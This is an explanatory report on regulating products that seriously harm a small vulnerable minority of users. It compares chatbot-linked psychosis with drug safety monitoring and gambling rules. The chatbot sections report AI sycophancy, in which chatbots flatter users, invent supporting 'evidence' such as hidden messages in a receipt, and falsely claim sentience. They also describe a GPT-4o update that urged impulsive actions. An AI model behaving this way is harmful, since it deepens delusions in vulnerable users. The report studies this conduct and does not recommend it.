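# Governing technologies whose harms concentrate in a small vulnerable minority of users

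## What does it mean for a product to be safe for most people and dangerous for a few?

A product causes concentrated harm when it severely harms a small share of its users and leaves most unharmed. Some medicines do this, as does gambling, and regulators have decades of experience with both. Social media may do it too. The newest candidate is the AI chatbot, a program such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that converses fluently for as long as the user does. Since 2025, journalists, clinicians and lawyers have linked chatbots to psychosis (loss of contact with reality), mania (abnormally high energy and little sleep, often with grandiose ideas) and suicide in a small share of users.

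Harm to a small minority of users is hard to govern because it barely changes a product's average effect, which is what most tests measure. But when a product has a huge number of users, even a tiny percentage of them is a lot of people.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 million people use an app for a year. Nearly all of them gain a little, say one point on a 100-point wellbeing scale, but one in 10,000 suffers a grave injury and loses 80 points. That is 10,000 people. The average effect is (99,990,000 × 1 − 10,000 × 80) ÷ 100,000,000, or about +0.99 points, so the maker could truthfully report that its app leaves people better off on average. If nobody had been harmed, the average would have been +1. The difference is too small to detect with a survey of ordinary size, and a trial with 1,000 participants would have roughly a 90% chance of including none of the injured.

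If the grave injury is an episode of psychosis, the harm is harder to count because people also have such episodes without the app. The *baseline rate* is how often the condition would occur among the same people without the product. Suppose 30,000 of the 100 million would have had a new episode that year anyway, and 40,000 do with the app. The 10,000 beyond the baseline are the *excess cases*, and only those can be attributed to the app.

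*Incidence* is the number of new cases in a population per unit of time, here 40 per 100,000 people a year. *Prevalence* is the share of a population that has the condition at a given time or during a given period. If episodes last six months on average, about 20,000 users are ill on any one day.

| | Without the app | With the app | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases in the year | 30,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 excess cases |
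| Incidence per 100,000 a year | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| People ill on a given day | 15,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Prevalence on a given day | 0.015% | 0.02% | 0.005 points |

Prevalence depends heavily on the period it covers. Over the whole year, 60,000 of the app's users are ill at some point (the 20,000 who were ill at the start plus the 40,000 new cases). That is 0.06% of users, three times the figure for a single day. A company's weekly percentage therefore cannot be compared directly with a hospital's yearly one.

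The 40,000 episodes are 10,000 more than would be expected without the app. A newspaper that blamed the app for all of them would overstate its toll fourfold, and a maker that said all these people would have fallen ill anyway would be ignoring the excess. A doctor with one such patient usually cannot tell whether the app caused the episode. The excess is also a net figure, so it would still be 10,000 if the app had caused 15,000 episodes and prevented 5,000, perhaps by giving lonely people some company.

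### Who is at risk, and who knows it

A user at risk is one more likely than most to come to serious harm. Sometimes the reason is lasting, such as a genetic variant that makes an ordinary dose of a medicine dangerous, or a psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia. Sometimes it is temporary, such as lost sleep or fear of losing a job, neither of which is a diagnosis. The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report, mentions a sleepless mother with an eight-week-old baby and a federal employee whose job was about to be cut. Both said ChatGPT had drawn them into talk of conspiracies or AI sentience. A first episode of illness also counts as temporary, though it may be the start of a lasting condition.

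The product can also create the vulnerability. Gambling is the familiar case, since players form the ruinous habit by playing. The evidence for chatbots is thinner, but they could plausibly do the same. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that a chatbot's constant availability may lead users to sleep less and withdraw from other people, and both raise the risk of psychosis. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, is building a questionnaire for problematic use, which he describes in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*. It covers functional dependence (whether the user can still complete tasks without a chatbot) and relational dependence (whether the user prefers the chatbot to family and friends). A check at sign-up would miss vulnerability that develops through use. Such vulnerability also weakens a maker's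 defence that the user had the problem from the start.

These causes often occur together in one person. Joseph Pierre and colleagues, who published the first clinical case of new-onset psychosis associated with a chatbot, described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. She had no history of psychosis, but she was short of sleep, took a prescribed stimulant and had immersed herself in long conversations with the chatbot.

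How many people are at risk is disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in August 2025 that most users can keep reality and role-play apart but that "a small percentage cannot", as quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman is 'uneasy' about the way people use ChatGPT* (2025). Mental health professionals gave the New York Times a more worrying estimate, reproduced in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, that people prone to delusional thinking may make up 5% to 15% of the population. The two statements may be about different groups, since most people at risk never come to harm. If 10% of the users in the invented example are at risk, that is 10 million people. Even if all 10,000 injuries fell on them, 999 in every 1,000 would be unharmed, so a rule that kept all of them away from the app would exclude 999 people for each one it protected.

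Users can protect themselves more easily if they know they belong to the vulnerable group. Someone with a diagnosis of schizophrenia can heed a warning, ask a doctor, or tell a relative what to watch for. Allan Brooks, who became convinced during a long exchange with ChatGPT of having made a fundamental mathematical discovery, reported no earlier mental health problems (Michigan Public, 2026). Such accounts are self-reported, and people can have an illness without knowing it, but those people would also have no reason to think a warning applied to them. Hospital records suggest that Brooks's position is common among those affected. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched their records and found that chatbot-related psychosis was rare overall but most common among people in a first episode, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *AI Psychosis More Common in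 Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). First-episode patients made up 61% of the cases (Dolan, *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, 2026). These patients have no earlier episode to compare with, and psychosis tends to take away the insight a person would need to notice it.

### How the worry about chatbots arose

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He reasoned that talking to a chatbot feels so much like talking to a person, and that few users understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoia. Østergaard says the hypothesis began as a gut feeling after he experimented with the programs. He later received letters from users and their relatives.

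*People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies* (Klee, 2025) described self-styled prophets who believed they had "awakened" a chatbot. In June 2025, the New York Times published a report centered on Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before asking it about the theory that the world is a simulation. The newspaper later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard says that chatbots almost certainly play a causal part, but adds that "my personal opinion is quite uninteresting" until someone tests the hypothesis.

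### Sycophancy and the spiral

Most explanations start from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Sycophancy comes partly from training, in which developers adjust a model to produce more of the answers that score well. The score depends partly on whether users like an answer, and people tend to like agreement.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The changes included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before launch, OpenAI's standard tests had looked good and the small sample of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but a few expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the good test and trial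 results, then began to withdraw it within days. The post gives no count of people harmed, so it doesn't prove that the harm was concentrated in a few users, but it does show how a developer can measure average satisfaction, get a good result and miss a dangerous trait.

Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that sycophancy can contribute to delusions, fixed beliefs that contrary evidence does not shift, in combination with two other chatbot habits, mirroring the user's language and generating new material around the user's ideas. Generating new material may matter as much as the flattery. One man, who later killed his mother and himself, asked ChatGPT to scan a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. ChatGPT praised his eye and claimed to find references to his mother, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. A chatbot also keeps responding when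 a friend would have got tired or gone home. Another man, with no previous mental illness, spent over 300 hours in conversation with one.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány and colleagues, 2025) simulated such exchanges about 300 times and found that paranoia in the user's messages increased paranoia in the chatbot's, and vice versa. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) asked whether the loop requires a gullible user. It imagined a user who starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, and who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence.

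In each round, the user states one of the two claims, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The bot has two pieces of evidence, each with a three in five chance of supporting the true claim. An impartial bot passes on one of them at random. A sycophantic bot picks or makes up whatever best supports what she just said. She treats the reply as honest evidence and updates her confidence. Each reply shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so if she starts at even odds, she will be over 99% confident in the false claim once twelve more replies have supported it than opposed it. The more she believes the false claim, the more often she states it, and the more support the sycophantic bot gives her for it.

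Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial bot, the user almost never became 99% sure of the falsehood. With a bot that was always sycophantic, the user became that sure half the time, and even one sycophantic reply in ten made this clearly more common than with the impartial bot. Restricting the bot to true statements and warning the user about sycophancy each helped, but neither solved the problem. The restricted bot could still select which truths to present.

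So in theory, the loop does not require mental illness. But the model's imagined user has no friends, newspaper or other source of evidence, and the model treats every user alike, so it cannot explain why most people who talk to sycophantic chatbots do not lose touch with reality. Augustin and colleagues concede that their own account has the same limitation, and say that it needs a complementary account of what makes some users vulnerable.

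Real conversations fit the picture. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to be longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. The large caveat is that Moore and colleagues kept only logs that showed signs of delusion and had no comparison group of unharmed users, whose chatbots may have flattered them just as much.

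### The quarrel over the name

Newspapers called this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Many clinicians dislike the name, and Sarma objects that it implies AI is the cause. One of his patients, who has bipolar disorder, takes a lot of showers when manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not a cause of it. Heavy chatbot use could likewise be an early sign of psychosis, or it could make a coming episode start earlier or become worse. Sarma prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis". He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but he doesn't rule it out.

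Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue that the label "AI psychosis" is too broad, since writers apply it to relapses of old illness, to new delusions and even to falling in love with a chatbot. They also consider it poor medicine to sort patients by what their delusions are about, because the conviction that the neighbours are spying occurs in both schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatment. Delusions about machines are not new either. In 1810 a physician described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. The label may also shame people into silence when they most need help. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, agree that it is probably not a new disorder, but point out that chatbots converse with their users, unlike books and films.

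Nielsen and Osler suggest that if chatbots could produce psychosis from scratch, clinics might expect to see far more cases. This is weaker than their other arguments, because the lack of such a rise is evidence against a common effect but only weak evidence against a rare one. In the invented example, the app causes 10,000 episodes a year, and most clinics would notice nothing unusual. Nielsen and Osler also argue for keeping the term because it puts pressure on companies that face little regulation.

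Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which refers to a symptom. The wider phrase "chatbot-linked psychiatric harm" covers the onset or worsening of psychosis, mania, suicidality or another psychiatric condition in connection with chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it. The wider phrase seems better for now because it includes suicides without delusions, which "AI psychosis" leaves out, and because, according to Augustin and colleagues, no reported case has established a causal relationship.

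### What a regulator can do

The basic options are much the same for a pill, a slot machine or a chatbot. A regulator can require a warning, which is cheap and helps mainly those who recognise themselves in it. It can order monitoring and leave the product on sale, which protects nobody at first but may in time reveal the excess cases. It can restrict access, by age or prescription or some kind of screening, provided someone can tell who is at risk. It can make the maker change the product for everyone, which also reaches users who have no idea that they are vulnerable, at some cost to those who never were. (Whether to single out users at risk or to change things for all is a dispute in its own right.)

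Another option is to take the product off the market. In the invented example, that would spare 10,000 people a catastrophe, but 99,990,000 others would each lose one point of wellbeing. Some users have more to lose than the average user, which is easy to overlook when the average loss is small. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model in August 2025, one user titled a Reddit post "4o saved my life. And now it's being shut down".

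## How do drug regulators handle a medicine that seriously harms a few patients?

Drug regulators have used all of these options, sometimes on a single medicine. Clozapine, an antipsychotic, left most markets in the 1970s after several patients in Finland died. It returned with compulsory blood tests, but regulators have recently relaxed the testing rules because the rules kept patients from a drug they needed. Regulators could change course because they kept collecting evidence after clozapine went on sale. They have to do this with every medicine because the trials before approval are too small to detect rare harms.

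### Why trials miss rare harms

An injury that no patient suffers in a trial of a new drug could still be fairly common. If none of n patients is injured, the true rate may be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each patient's risk is p, the chance that all n escape injury is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that chance at 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, as a check on claims that a drug is safe because no serious events were seen.

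Most new medicines reach the market after trials in a few thousand people, too few to rule out rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular injury, it might still strike one patient in 1,000. A trial needs 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one person who suffers a harm that strikes one in 10,000.

A trial has to be even larger if people also get the condition without the drug. In the invented example of the app, new cases of psychosis rise from 30 to 40 per 100,000 people. By the standard formula, a one-year randomised trial would need about 550,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

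Trials can also miss harms for reasons other than their size. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, point out that a trial may exclude certain kinds of patient or end before the harm appears. The excluded patients are often the ones most at risk. Hammad and colleagues also warn that an average risk can hide a much higher risk in a subgroup unless someone analyses that subgroup separately.

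### From a report to a decision

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale, usually starts when a doctor, pharmacist or patient suspects that a medicine caused an injury and reports it to the maker or the regulator. In the United States these spontaneous reports are voluntary for doctors and patients, but a maker that receives one must normally forward it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to openFDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview*. The agency used to process about six million reports a year in seven databases, covering products from vaccines to pet food, and is now merging them into one system (FDA, 2026).

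Analysts then search the reports for a safety signal, a pattern that suggests a product may cause a harm and that calls for a proper study. The obvious calculation would be to divide the injured by the number of users, but the database holds only reports and has no record of people who took the drug and stayed well. So analysts compare reports with other reports. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, set out a simple way to do this. They asked whether a given reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs. Here is an example with invented numbers:

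| | Reports of psychosis | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 | 200,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]. For drug X that is 3% divided by 0.5%, or 6. Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal if there were at least three reports, the ratio was at least 2, and the chi-squared value was at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. They tried the method on 15 newly marketed drugs in the Yellow Card database of British reports and got 481 signals. About 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, which suggests the method can detect real reactions. Another 13% were probably symptoms of the illness under treatment, and the remaining 17% needed further study.

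A ratio of 6 does not mean that drug X makes psychosis six times as likely. Nor does it give the incidence, because the ratio is 6 whether the 30 cases come from 10,000 users (one in 333) or 10 million (one in 333,333). It also does not show how many cases went unreported, or whether the drug caused any of the 30. A single report can list several drugs and several reactions without linking a particular drug to a particular reaction.

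Publicity can distort the ratio too. FDA slides list media attention and class-action lawsuits among the factors that affect reporting. If a newspaper article about drug X prompts 30 more people to report psychosis, the ratio jumps to 11.7 even though the drug is no more dangerous. If the article instead prompts 4,000 people to report nausea, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the signal disappears.

To find out whether a signal is real, researchers use population records such as insurance claims, hospital files and prescription registers. These records include users who were not harmed, so researchers can calculate the incidence of the harm and compare it with the incidence among similar people who did not take the drug. Similar people are hard to find because the illness itself can affect the outcome. For example, depression makes people suicidal and also leads doctors to prescribe antidepressants,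 so users of antidepressants will have more suicidal thoughts than non-users even if the drugs are harmless. Hammad and colleagues call this confounding by indication. Researchers often deal with it by comparing users with people who have just started a different drug for the same illness.

The regulator can then close the case, revise the label, add a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American label), restrict who may prescribe the drug, or take it off the market. Regulators usually rely on several kinds of evidence. When the European Medicines Agency (2025) reviewed clozapine, it considered spontaneous reports, published research, a study of health records and data from the drug's maker.

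### Clozapine and compulsory blood tests

Clozapine is the most effective drug for the third or so of people with schizophrenia who get too little relief from ordinary antipsychotics. In the trial that led to its return (Kane et al., 1988), 30% of such patients responded to clozapine within six weeks, compared with 4% of those on chlorpromazine, an older antipsychotic. People who take clozapine also have lower rates of suicide.

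But clozapine can destroy a patient's neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, and an ordinary infection may then be fatal. Doctors call a severe loss of neutrophils agranulocytosis. According to *Distinctive pattern of neutrophil count change in clozapine-associated, life-threatening agranulocytosis*, ten of about 3,000 Finnish patients developed it in the 1970s and seven of them died, though other accounts put the deaths at eight or nine. There is little doubt that clozapine was the cause, because the condition is otherwise so rare. *Clozapine-induced agranulocytosis* reports a rate of 0.38% among more than 99,000 patients in an American registry, compared with a few cases per million in the general population. Almost every case among clozapine users would therefore not have happened without the drug, which is far from true of psychosis among chatbot users.

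When clozapine returned, regulators required blood tests. *Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias* describes the British version as a traffic light system. A green result means continue treatment, amber means test more often and red means stop it. Patients with two red results in a row go into a shared database, and doctors may not prescribe them clozapine again within its licence. Testing is weekly for 18 weeks, then fortnightly until the end of the first year and every four weeks after that.

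The tests cannot prevent the fall in neutrophils, but they let doctors stop the drug in time. Verdoux, Bittner and colleagues (2025), in *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, cite a meta-analysis of 108 studies with 448,647 users. About 0.9% of users developed severe neutropenia (the same condition as agranulocytosis), and one in 7,700 died of it. Roughly 1.4% of severe cases were therefore fatal, compared with seven in ten in Finland. Monitoring probably explains much of the difference, but hospitals have also become better at treating infections in such patients, and the data do not separate the two effects.

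The meta-analysis also showed that 84% of the severe cases occurred in the first 18 weeks. Yet European rules required monthly tests for as long as the patient took the drug, which could be decades. Verdoux and colleagues, a group of psychiatrists and pharmacologists from 18 countries, argue that this discouraged doctors from prescribing clozapine and patients from taking it. They cite a comparison of national rules in which countries with stricter monitoring used less clozapine but had no less agranulocytosis. Many people of African or Caribbean descent have naturally low but harmless neutrophil counts, and the standard thresholds also prevented them from starting clozapine or forced them to stop.

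The United States went further than most countries in enforcing the tests. From 2015, a single national programme required prescribers and pharmacies to be certified and patients to enrol. Pharmacists normally had to check a patient's neutrophil count in the system before dispensing clozapine. But the FDA (2024) reported, in a correction to its briefing document, that 64,208 patients had received the drug through exceptions for cases where not all the programme's conditions were met.

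In November 2024 the FDA asked two advisory committees whether the programme was still necessary. The *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (FDA, 2024) record two votes of 14 to 1, one against the need to document and verify blood results through the programme and the other against its compulsory training. Members noted that doctors already monitor patients on other dangerous drugs without such enforcement. Some worried that the programme's focus on neutrophils had distracted prescribers from clozapine's other dangers, including severe constipation and inflammation of the heart muscle. Others accepted that some patients would miss tests, but thought untreated schizophrenia was more dangerous. The one member who voted to keep the blood checks thought they had a role in the first 18 weeks.

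The FDA ended the programme on 13 June 2025. It said that prescribers now understood the risk much better than in 1989, that the label was enough to keep clozapine's benefits greater than its risks, and that the programme could make it harder for patients to get treatment (FDA, 2025). It still advises the same blood tests, but pharmacists no longer have to see the result before dispensing the tablets.

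European regulators kept the tests compulsory but made them less frequent. *Clozapine* (2025), a letter to doctors published by the Italian medicines agency AIFA, sets out the new schedule: weekly tests for 18 weeks, monthly tests for the rest of the first year, and tests every 12 weeks in the second. After two years without neutropenia, one test a year is enough. This schedule follows the timing of the risk more closely than the American all-or-nothing choice and is close to what the lone dissenter in Washington wanted.

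It is too early to say whether the American decision was right. Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*, examined the records of 201,335 American adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. The rate of new clozapine prescriptions rose from about 12 to 26 per 10,000 patients a month between March 2025 and April 2026, but the share of patients on the drug rose only from 6% to 7%. The average number of new prescriptions a month fell slightly. The rate rose because the number of patients in the records fell faster, so part of the increase may reflect which patients remained in the database. The study did not measure deaths from infection, so it cannot show whether the change led to more of them.

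### Abacavir and a genetic test

Doctors can identify most of the patients at risk from abacavir, an HIV drug, before the first dose. Between 5% and 8% of patients used to develop what looked like an allergic reaction, with fever, rash and vomiting, usually within six weeks. Patients who stopped and later took the drug again could die within hours. In 2002 two research groups linked the reaction to a variant of HLA-B, an immune gene.

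Mallal, Phillips and colleagues (2008) tested screening as a remedy in PREDICT-1, a trial reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They randomly assigned 1,956 patients from 19 countries to two groups. In one, doctors tested for the variant first and gave carriers a different drug. In the other, patients started abacavir without a test, as was then usual. Because fever and rash have many causes, the investigators checked each suspected reaction by putting abacavir on the patient's skin and watching for a response. They confirmed reactions in 2.7% of the untested group and in none of the tested group. Roughly 800 tested patients took the drug, so by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one in 270, but later experience has supported the result.

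The test also keeps some patients off abacavir who would not have reacted to it. In the untested group, only 48% of the carriers who took the drug had a confirmed reaction. This figure is the test's *positive predictive value*, the share of people flagged by a test who have the condition (here, a tendency to react). About 5.6% of patients carry the variant, so among 1,000 patients the test keeps 56 off abacavir, about 27 of whom would have reacted. That is about one needless exclusion for each patient protected, compared with 999 in the invented app example.

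In July 2008, the FDA recommended screening all new patients. Screening was easier to adopt because the excluded patients lost little, since they could take other HIV drugs, and because each patient needs only one blood test in a lifetime. Few harms have a single cause this strong, and no known risk factor for psychosis is nearly as strong.

### Natalizumab and restricted access

Natalizumab cut relapses of multiple sclerosis by about two-thirds in a two-year trial. The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on first-year results, and three months later its makers suspended sales. Three trial participants had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection caused by a common and usually harmless virus, and two of them had died.

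Yousry and colleagues (2006) then looked for signs of the infection in the examinations, brain scans and spinal fluid of 3,116 people who had taken the drug in trials. They found no further cases. They estimated the risk at about one in 1,000 over an average of 18 months of treatment, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. Many patients told the FDA that they would accept such a risk to avoid becoming disabled.

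In June 2006 natalizumab returned to the American market under a programme called TOUCH. Only registered doctors may prescribe it, and only registered centres may give the monthly infusion. Before each infusion, a nurse goes through a checklist of new symptoms with the patient and can withhold the dose. The doctor must reassess the patient at three months, at six months, and every six months after that. The programme makes sure that patients have heard of the risk and gives staff a chance to spot early symptoms while stopping the drug can still help, but it does not prevent the infection.

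Returning natalizumab to the market also allowed researchers to find out which patients were in danger. Bloomgren and colleagues (2012), some of whom worked for the maker, counted 212 cases among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000, and 46 of those patients had died. The risk was about twice the original estimate, largely because it grows with the length of treatment and the trial patients had not taken the drug for long. It also varied more than a hundredfold between patients. Those with no antibodies to the virus had a risk of at most 0.09 per 1,000, while those who had antibodies, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system and had been on natalizumab for more than two years had a risk of 11 per 1,000. Few patients had a risk close to the average. Doctors now use an antibody test to decide who should start natalizumab and who should stop.

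### False alarms

Clozapine, abacavir and natalizumab each cause a distinctive injury that is very rare in people who do not take them. Suicidal thoughts are much harder to trace to a medicine, because they are common and the illness being treated can also cause them.

Varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, went on sale in 2006. After heavily publicised reports of suicidal behaviour, the FDA added a boxed warning in 2009. Thomas Moore, Curt Furberg and colleagues (2011) found that varenicline accounted for 90% of the reported cases of depression and suicidal behaviour among American users of stop-smoking treatments. The odds that a report concerned such a case were over eight times as high for varenicline as for nicotine products. But smokers have more mental illness than other people, and giving up nicotine can itself cause low mood, so the drug may not have caused all of these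 cases.

The FDA required the makers of varenicline and of bupropion, another stop-smoking drug, to run a large trial. Anthenelli and colleagues (2016) published the results of EAGLES, in which 8,144 smokers received varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo for 12 weeks. About half had a psychiatric disorder, so this was a trial that deliberately included people at risk. Moderate or severe psychiatric side effects occurred as follows:

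| | Varenicline | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers without a psychiatric disorder | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Smokers with a psychiatric disorder | 6.5% | 4.9% |

Among smokers without a psychiatric disorder, the varenicline group had fewer side effects than the placebo group, a difference not easily explained by chance. Among those with a disorder, the varenicline group had more, but that difference could be due to chance. Near the end of treatment, 33.5% of the varenicline group had stopped smoking, compared with 12.5% of the placebo group, so smokers who avoided the drug because of the warning missed a better chance of quitting. The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016, after seven years.

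EAGLES ruled out an effect on anything like the scale that the reports had suggested, but it did not prove that varenicline never makes anyone suicidal. Nobody on varenicline died by suicide, but about 2,000 participants took it, so by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one in 670. For smokers with a psychiatric disorder, the margin of error ran from slightly fewer side effects than on placebo to 3.6 percentage points more.

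The harm from antidepressants was better established, and the dispute is about the warning. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against 2% on placebo, and nobody died by suicide. Because the trials were randomised, the severity of the patients' depression cannot easily explain the difference. That October the agency ordered a boxed warning advising doctors to watch young patients closely.

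A later FDA analysis by Stone and colleagues (2009), covering 372 trials with nearly 100,000 adults, shows how an average can mislead. Across adults of all ages, antidepressants did not increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour. But in psychiatric patients under 25 the odds were 1.6 times as high as on placebo (a result just short of statistical significance), and in those aged 65 or over they were about 0.4 times as high. The FDA had already extended the warning to young adults in 2007.

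It is unclear whether the warning did more harm than good. Lu and colleagues (2014) followed the records of several million members of American health plans. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% lower among adolescents than the earlier trend predicted, 24% lower among young adults and 15% lower among older adults, to whom the warning did not apply. Over the same period, poisonings with psychiatric drugs, the study's stand-in for suicide attempts, rose by 22% among adolescents and 34% among young adults, while suicides did not change.

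Researchers at Harvard's injury research centre objected that psychiatric drug poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, and that other national data showed no such rise. Soumerai and colleagues (2024) in effect replied with a systematic review of the 11 studies with the strongest designs, out of 34 they found. They concluded that the warnings had reduced diagnosis and treatment of depression and had been followed by more poisonings and suicides.

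The fall in treatment seems well established, since it appears in several datasets and came soon after the warnings. The link to suicide is much less certain, because youth suicide has many causes and studies of trends before and after a national warning have no unwarned group of young Americans for comparison. The fall in treatment among older adults suggests that a warning meant for one group can also deter people outside it from treatment.

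The most recent case concerns GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which treat diabetes and obesity. The versions sold for weight loss carried a warning about suicidal thoughts from the start, because of experience with older, unrelated weight-loss drugs. From 2010 to 2023, the FDA received 265 reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in users of these or similar medicines, according to a Reuters count cited in KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*. Schoretsanitis and colleagues (2024) found a modest statistical signal for semaglutide in the World Health Organization's database of reports.

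The FDA began investigating GLP-1 drugs in July 2023. Individual trials had too few cases to be conclusive, so it pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or in psychosis, depression or anxiety. It also compared the insurance records of 1.16 million people with diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug with those of 1.08 million who started another type of diabetes medicine. Intentional self-harm was no more common in the GLP-1 group. On 13 January 2026 the agency asked the makers to remove the warning (FDA, 2026).

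This is about as thorough as drug safety monitoring gets, and it took two and a half years. It is strong evidence against a general effect, but weaker evidence about people who were already mentally ill, because the main weight-loss trials of semaglutide excluded anyone with recent major depression or a past suicide attempt. The insurance study did not have these exclusions, but it measured recorded self-harm and would have missed most suicidal thoughts.

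### What the system depends on

All of this depends partly on a prescriber, who has to order the blood test, read the gene result or decide against the next infusion. The FDA could end its clozapine programme only because it trusted doctors to keep testing. Prescriptions also leave records, which is how researchers knew that 2.2 million people had started one of two kinds of diabetes drug. Medicines sold without a prescription have labels and a reporting system, but the safeguards for clozapine, abacavir and natalizumab would not work for them.

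Regulators also need to know how much of a drug patients took and for how long. Patients' records usually show the prescribed dose and duration, so researchers can see that clozapine is most dangerous in the first months and natalizumab after the second year. But the dose a patient takes can differ from the one prescribed. When American pharmacies began to supply their own versions of semaglutide in vials, some patients drew up five to 20 times the intended dose, and the FDA issued an alert.

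The product must also stay the same. A clozapine tablet sold today contains the same molecule as one sold in 1990, so Australian and New Zealand researchers could pool patients from a 32-year period in one study.

Finally, the law has to make companies report harm. American drug makers have 15 days to report any reaction that is both serious and unexpected. In 2008 the FDA received more than 530,000 reports, only about 33,000 of them directly (U.S. Pharmacist's *Reporting Adverse Drug Events*). Makers sent most of the rest, so without that duty the agency would have seen only a small fraction of the evidence. A maker must also satisfy the regulator before changing a medicine's formula, whereas OpenAI could change GPT-4o for all its users at once in April 2025 without outside approval.

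## How does gambling regulation protect players who lose control?

In Great Britain, the company that takes a player's bets must also notice when the player is losing control and act on it. Gambling has no equivalent of the prescriber. Online operators are well placed to notice, because they record every deposit and bet, whereas a drug maker seldom knows who takes its pills. But operators have less reason to act, because players who have lost control bring in a large part of their revenue.

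### How many players have a problem

Most surveys measure problem gambling with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a 2001 Canadian questionnaire. Its nine questions cover the past 12 months and include whether people have bet more than they could afford to lose, gone back another day to win back their losses, or borrowed money to gamble. Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 3 for "almost always", for a maximum of 27. A score of 1 or 2 counts as low risk and 3 to 7 as moderate risk. People who score 8 or more count as problem gamblers, meaning that gambling has harmed them and they may have lost control of it. Someone can reach 8 by answering "sometimes" to eight of the nine questions, so a high score is not a diagnosis.

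The Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* found that 2.4% of adults, or about 1.3 million people, scored 8 or more in 2025 (margin of error 1.9% to 2.8%). The share was 4% among adults who had gambled in the past year and 10.4% among gamblers aged 18 to 24. Online slots players were at least five times as likely as the average gambler to score that high, and roughly one in five did. These minorities are much larger than the one user in 10,000 in the invented app example, and a survey can measure them.

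Survey estimates of problem gambling vary. The NHS's Health Survey for England put it at about 1% of adults in 2024, while the Gambling Commission's survey put it at 2.7% for the same year, as SBC News (2026) reported. *High Stakes* (2023), the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's white paper on gambling reform, estimated that Great Britain had around 300,000 problem gamblers. That is less than a quarter of the Commission's latest figure, but the number almost certainly did not quadruple in two years.

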